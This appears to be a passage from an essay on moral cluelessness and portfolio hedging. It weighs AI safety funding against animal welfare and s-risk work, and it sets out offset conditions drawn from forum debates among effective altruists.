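The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that resembles hedging. In his example, a donor chooses among three grants, and the probability of some claim could be almost anything. One risky grant does 60 units of good if the claim is true and none if it is false, the other does the reverse, and a safe grant does 5 units either way. Neither risky grant beats the safe one under every distribution. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the risky grants is worth 30 units in expectation, whatever the probability of the claim. The donor can therefore justifiably prefer the coin toss to the safe grant, which contradicts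 DiGiovanni's conclusion. Splitting the money evenly between the risky grants also gives 30 units.

Thornley generalises the point. Under standard assumptions, any action that isn't best under at least one plausible distribution is worse than some random mixture of other actions. This would rule out doing nothing only if doing nothing were never best. DiGiovanni's defenders can say that doing nothing is best under some distributions, because everything a donor might fund backfires under them.

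It is also hard to tell which actions the argument rules out. Thornley proposed comparing an action with slight variants, such as a donation one cent larger or smaller, but he conceded in the comments that this test does not work.

He recommends instead choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one plausible distribution, but this advice doesn't favour hedging. With constant returns and fixed weights, a mix is worth the average of its parts, so it can never be uniquely best. Thornley's donor would therefore fund H, F or W alone. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought that being best under one distribution was very weak support for an action, because the same action might look terrible under another.

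Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to the maximality rule itself, because it allows a single distribution to rule out a preference that holds under all the others. He proposed that preferences should come in degrees, which could be measured, for example, by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths.

With equal weights, F's total in St. Jules's example runs from −10 to 1,110. Because the low end is negative, the maximality rule cannot rank F above doing nothing. Vinding's formula gives F a score of 0.98 out of 1, which seems more sensible. But the formula also slightly favours F or W alone over the 1:4:5 mix, since F and W each have a midpoint of 550, compared with 497.5 for the mix. So if Vinding is right, a donor with fixed weights has less need to hedge. Clifton mainly doubted that donors could say even to what degree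 one option is better, because the ends of real ranges are so vague.

The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 and reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. But they were hardly neutral, since DiGiovanni was judging criticisms of his own argument alongside Clifton and Mogensen, who had defended the maximality rule.

Bracketing would help St. Jules more. It means basing a decision only on the consequences one is not clueless about. A donor who accepts it could leave far-future beings out of the table, as St. Jules suggested to guneyulasturker, and hedge among the three remaining groups. The pseudonymous author Impartial Partially shared second place for an essay defending one version, which starts from what is better or worse for each individual. Aldred and Tremlett quote DiGiovanni as saying that the essay moved him towards that version. DiGiovanni still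 doubted that it would guide action, because a donation to bednets seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and donors have no clue how the two balance.

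## What does hedging imply for work on AI risk?

Much of the work on AI risk aims to stop advanced AI from wiping out humanity, but it isn't obvious that success would be good for animals. St. Jules pointed out in 2020 that human extinction would end factory farming, and that a complete extinction could also end any suffering in the wild by wiping out wild animals. If only humans died out, nobody would be left to help wild animals. And if humans survive, they could spread animal suffering to other planets.

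St. Jules expected a preference for robustly positive portfolios to move some resources from extinction risk to animals and s-risks. A donor who funds only extinction risk work can't rule out that it harms animals in expectation, so to make their portfolio robustly positive they have to add something that helps animals. The link with s-risks is less clear, because AI could cause extinction or something far worse, and work that prevents one might also prevent the other or make it more likely.

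### Does AI safety work reduce suffering?

In October 2021, St. Jules asked the forum why anyone should expect a given piece of AI safety work to lower s-risks on balance. An AI that killed everyone and had no interest in consciousness might leave a universe with very little suffering. Exceptions include cases where the AI creates suffering as a by-product, for instance by running simulations, or has to deal with other agents who care about suffering. But in general, safety work that prevents extinction also leaves more futures in which someone fills space with minds that can suffer.

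Steven Byrnes, who noted that he had a conflict of interest, gave the fullest answer. He compared building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and almost nobody wants astronomical suffering. Some other spots on the board have very bad scores, and these represent AIs with goals vaguely like the ones their programmers intended. A dart that misses the board scores zero, because an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to fill the universe with suffering.

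Helping developers give AI the goals they intend could do harm if its goals would otherwise be nothing like the intended ones. Byrnes thought developers would roughly succeed anyway, since everyone wants their AI to do what they want and the obvious techniques are good enough for that. Better techniques would then bring the AI's goals closer to what developers intend. He warned that this depended on the kind of AI he expected, and that other designs might end up with random goals despite reasonable efforts.

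St. Jules was not convinced, even assuming that every dart hits the board. An AI with more human values may be more interested in creating sentient beings, which could mean more suffering if something goes wrong or if the AI comes into conflict with other agents. Some of the worst outcomes may therefore come from near misses. Byrnes himself mentioned that a single flipped bit in a computer's memory could turn "minimize suffering" into "maximize suffering".

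Byrnes replied that safety research includes working out whether anyone should try to give an AI human values at all. He expected planning to beat not planning, just as a team that spends an hour studying the rules of a new board game should beat a team that watches television. But in the game, both teams know what counts as winning and one team's notes don't help the other, whereas people with different priorities can use whatever AI safety researchers publish. St. Jules worried that research on teaching human values to AI would contribute to risky attempts to do it, whatever the researchers concluded.

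Byrnes suspected St. Jules was calling himself clueless whenever he could imagine any downside. A firefighter doesn't hold back from hosing a burning wall just because anything might happen if the wall gets wet. Byrnes thought only a comparably clear and strong reason against a project should outweigh a clear and strong reason for it. St. Jules answered that he did see strong reasons on both sides of AI safety work. His test was whether a reasonable person could disagree about the trade-off after working through it in detail.

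Byrnes claimed that most technical safety research is helpful on some plausible views and harmful on none. He thought St. Jules believed that almost all of it is helpful on some views and harmful on others, and St. Jules agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. St. Jules also quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who kept concluding that AI-related interventions were "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". Byrnes thought Muehlhauser was referring to AI governance, and said he would not be surprised if many more projects in that area had serious downsides.

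Neither of them checked papers to see who was right. But Byrnes's category of harmless research looks small if farmed animals count, because any research that makes human extinction less likely also makes factory farming more likely to continue. A better candidate is research aimed only at the worst outcomes, such as his example of studying what a flipped bit would do to an AI's goals.

Even if St. Jules is right about the share, the field could still be doing more good than harm. He suggested testing its whole portfolio by asking, for each trade-off, whether almost every reasonable and informed person would think it a good one. If not, the next question is whether something else in the portfolio makes up for the possible harm.

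### How much animal work would offset AI safety?

St. Jules did not say how large such an offset would have to be, but for two interventions his method gives a simple condition. Suppose that each unit of money spent on AI safety helps humans by at least b₁ and harms animals by at most c₁. Each unit spent on animal work helps animals by at least b₂ and harms humans by at most c₂. If a donor spends s on safety and a on animals, the worst cases are positive when:

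- Animals: b₂a − c₁s > 0, so a/s must be more than c₁/b₂
- Humans: b₁s − c₂a > 0, so a/s must be less than b₁/c₂

A ratio can satisfy both only if c₁/b₂ < b₁/c₂, or equivalently c₁c₂ < b₁b₂. The donor doesn't need to compare humans with animals, because b₁ and c₂ are both in human units and c₁ and b₂ are both in animal units.

For example, let b₁ be 100, c₁ 60, b₂ 40 and c₂ 20. The donor must then spend between 1.5 and 5 times as much on animals as on safety, so safety can get anything from a sixth to two fifths of the budget. With 1 unit for safety and 3 for animals, humans gain at least 100 − 60 = 40 and animals gain at least 120 − 60 = 60.

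Suppose that survival might lead to factory farms on thousands of planets, so that c₁ is a million. The donor would have to spend more than 25,000 times as much on animals as on safety, but also less than 5 times as much, which is impossible. No mix works once c₁ reaches 200. If the animal work did no harm to humans, the upper limit would disappear, but safety would still get less than $4 of every $100,000. As with fanaticism, a small probability of a vast harm is enough to cause this.

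Animal work can offset the animal suffering that safety work adds if it reduces suffering in the futures where humans survive. Let V be how much more animals would suffer if humans survive than if they die out. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, that a unit of safety spending raises this by 0.01 percentage points, and that a unit of animal spending reduces V by at least 0.05%. The safety spending then adds 0.0001V to expected suffering, while the animal spending removes at least 0.8 × 0.0005V = 0.0004V. One unit of animal spending therefore offsets at least four units of safety spending, however large V is.

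So a donor may still be able to hedge if the stakes are astronomical on both sides. But a campaign for better cages today is unlikely to reduce animal suffering by a fixed percentage for millions of years. To hedge, the donor would need to fund animal work that changes how humans or AIs treat animals for as long as the suffering could last.

### Pairing AI safety with AI work for animals

Some advocates already try to do this, for instance by persuading AI companies to include animal welfare in their models' values. In March 2026, Jim Buhler considered whether combining such work with AI safety could be good for both humans and animals.

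Buhler claimed that nobody has good reason to presume AI safety is good for animals overall, but did not claim that it is bad for them. Human survival would mean more farmed animal suffering than an AI takeover that ends farming, even if humans later banned farming. To be better for animals overall, survival would have to benefit wild animals by more than it harms farmed ones. People might deliberately help wild animals, or might reduce their numbers by taking over their habitats, which would be good if most wild animals have bad lives. Buhler thought both possibilities too speculative to rely on. One writer had given a 65% probability that humans will reduce wild animal numbers and that this will be good, and Buhler saw no reason to think 65% more reasonable than 37%.

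There may be far more wild animals than farmed ones, but that does little to strengthen the case for preventing human extinction, which depends on how much difference humans make to the animals. Buhler argued that extinction would end all farming, whereas even well-meaning survivors might relieve only a small part of the suffering in the wild.

Buhler set two conditions for the hedge. The animal work must be good for humans, or at least harm them less than AI safety helps them. The donor must also get the allocation right, so that the animal work compensates for the harm to animals.

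The first condition is about c₂. If the animal work does humans no harm, there is no upper limit on how much of it the donor can fund. If it does some harm, the amount of animal work the donor needs determines whether that harm is small enough, so the two conditions must be checked together. Animal work could harm humans by making a catastrophe more likely, for example if researchers gave up promising work on keeping AI under control in order to make AI kinder to animals.

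A donor doesn't need the "exact" allocation that Buhler asked for. In the example above, giving anywhere from 1.5 to 5 times as much to animal work as to AI safety would do, and a donor who isn't sure of those limits can aim for the middle. But Buhler is right that deep uncertainty makes the limits hard to find. The donor needs an upper bound on the harm that AI safety does to animals and a lower bound on the good that the animal work does.

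The floor may be the harder of the two. St. Jules thought that animal advocacy would probably reduce s-risks by making people care about more kinds of beings, but he also listed ways it could increase them. Concern for animals may go along with environmentalism, which could lead people to preserve or spread wild nature and the suffering in it. There could also be near misses, in which an AI built to care about animals gets something important wrong. If these risks make the animal work's worst case for animals negative, it is no use as a hedge.

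### Leaving the offset for later

In his original post, St. Jules noted that the harm and the benefit that makes up for it can come at very different times, and in a later edit he allowed donors to leave some of the hedging until afterwards. A donor could then fund AI safety now and help animals once it is clearer what they need, without having to know c₁ and b₂ today.

One reason for this order is that extinction is irreversible, whereas survivors can still change how they treat animals. A commenter called ofer made a similar case in reply to St. Jules's 2021 question. He thought the best option, even for people mainly concerned with suffering, was to try to reach a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully about what to do with the future. Preventing extinction makes that more likely. He also warned that people who had spent years on AI safety, himself included, were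 probably biased towards thinking it does good.

DiGiovanni replied to St. Jules's suggestion in June 2025, arguing that later generations can't repair a harm that has become irreversible by the time they know how. They also may not want to repair it if people who share the donor's values have too little influence by then.

Both problems seem serious for AI. If factory farming grows for another 20 years, later campaigners can still shut it down, and the donor can try to make up for the suffering it causes until then by helping other animals. But if powerful AI systems permanently adopt goals that ignore animals, there may be nothing left for the campaigners to do.

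The prospect of irreversible change strengthens the case for doing the animal work now. If an AI's goals will become permanent, getting it to care about animals beforehand could reduce their suffering for as long as the AI lasts, which could be enough to match an astronomical harm. But mistakes would also become permanent, so the donor would need to be especially sure that the animal work can't backfire.

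### When the safety work itself could backfire

The argument so far has assumed that AI safety work reliably benefits humans, by b₁. DiGiovanni's example of a campaign to pause AI development shows how a donor might be unable to count on even that benefit. Macé, who later wrote the proof about adding up effects, wrote the example for him. It concerns only whether a pause would make extinction less likely, leaving aside animals and the far future.

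A pause could give researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to prepare. But it might come when the most advanced models are still too different from the dangerous ones for the extra research to be much use. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms could accumulate, making progress very fast once the pause ends. Less careful developers could also take the lead. So the person in the example can't say whether a pause would help.

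DiGiovanni did not insist that everyone should be unsure about pausing. He also collected similar worries about other work. Research on controlling AI systems that nobody fully trusts might speed up the race between companies more than it helps make AI safe. Public tests of AI capabilities might help companies improve their systems more than they help governments regulate them.

If b₁ is negative, no amount of animal work will fix the portfolio unless that work also benefits humans, so the donor has to hedge within extinction risk first. There is only one component here, so by Macé's proof a mix of uncertain interventions can help only if one tends to do well where another does badly. For example, a campaign for a pause could do badly if reckless developers ignore the pause, but that is also when monitoring them would be valuable. A donor might fund both if the monitoring would catch enough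 of these developers.

Others think a pause would clearly be good. In the comments on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* (2025), one person called stopping AI development robustly good. Johan, who wrote the post, was less sure about campaigning for it. He told another commenter, Guillaume, that the founders of the campaign group PauseAI may have done more harm than good in quite a few possible worlds, since some early supporters seemed open to violence. In a further comment, someone defended the group, saying that it had never condoned violence and that most political campaigns attract a radical fringe. By St. Jules's test, this looks like a case where reasonable people disagree.

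### Individuals or the whole community?

Johan mainly argued that nobody knows how valuable AI safety work is, so people should spread their efforts across causes and moral views. Someone could do this by earning money to donate, or could specialise in one cause as part of a wider community that works on a mix of them.

A commenter called Jan thought that this made sense for a large foundation or for the community, but that the usual argument against splitting small donations also applied to individual careers. Mo Putera replied that Jan had missed Johan's point, which was that moral uncertainty and cluelessness leave people unable to calculate the expected value in the first place.

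Another commenter, Jim, objected that if Johan was clueless about AI safety, he should give it no weight in his portfolio. Johan came to agree, and added that specialising in it then made no sense for the community either. But St. Jules's 2020 example is a counterexample to Jim's claim. The donor in it can't say that any of the three interventions does more good than harm, yet needs all three for a robustly positive mix. Being clueless about an intervention's overall effect is no reason to leave it out if it reliably helps some group. AI safety work might do that because, as Guillaume pointed out in the same discussion, preventing extinction is good for the people alive today and in the next few generations, whatever it does in the long run. It remains open whether a given project makes extinction less likely.

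Individuals have a more practical difficulty because most people have one job. In the example with a ratio of 1.5 to 5, someone who works full-time on AI safety would have to direct at least 1.5 times the value of that work to animals. Few people could do this by donating part of their salary. A safety researcher and two full-time animal advocates could easily do it together, if each person's work is about equally valuable.

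If the effective altruism community hedges as a group, its members can still specialise, but not necessarily in the causes they work on now. St. Jules noted that work on global health and extinction risk makes up some of the largest parts of the community's portfolio, and that both are plausibly harmful overall because of their effects on animals. Many more people might therefore have to work on animals and s-risks. Suppose the community spends a tenth as much on animals as on AI safety, but needs to spend at least 1.5 times as much on animals as on AI safety to be hedged. A new donor who wants to help close the gap should give everything to animals. If the community were already spending three times as much on animals as on AI safety, the same donor could give to either.

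St. Jules had doubts about deciding as that particular community, but accepted that its members might have practical reasons to coordinate. Vasco Grilo shared those doubts in 2023 and went further, writing that people should try to improve "the portfolio of the universe", not their own or their community's. Someone who takes that view has no special reason to ensure that any one donor or group does better than nothing on every worldview. The only advice left is to avoid dominated portfolios, and in the two-part example, giving everything to AI safety is not dominated.
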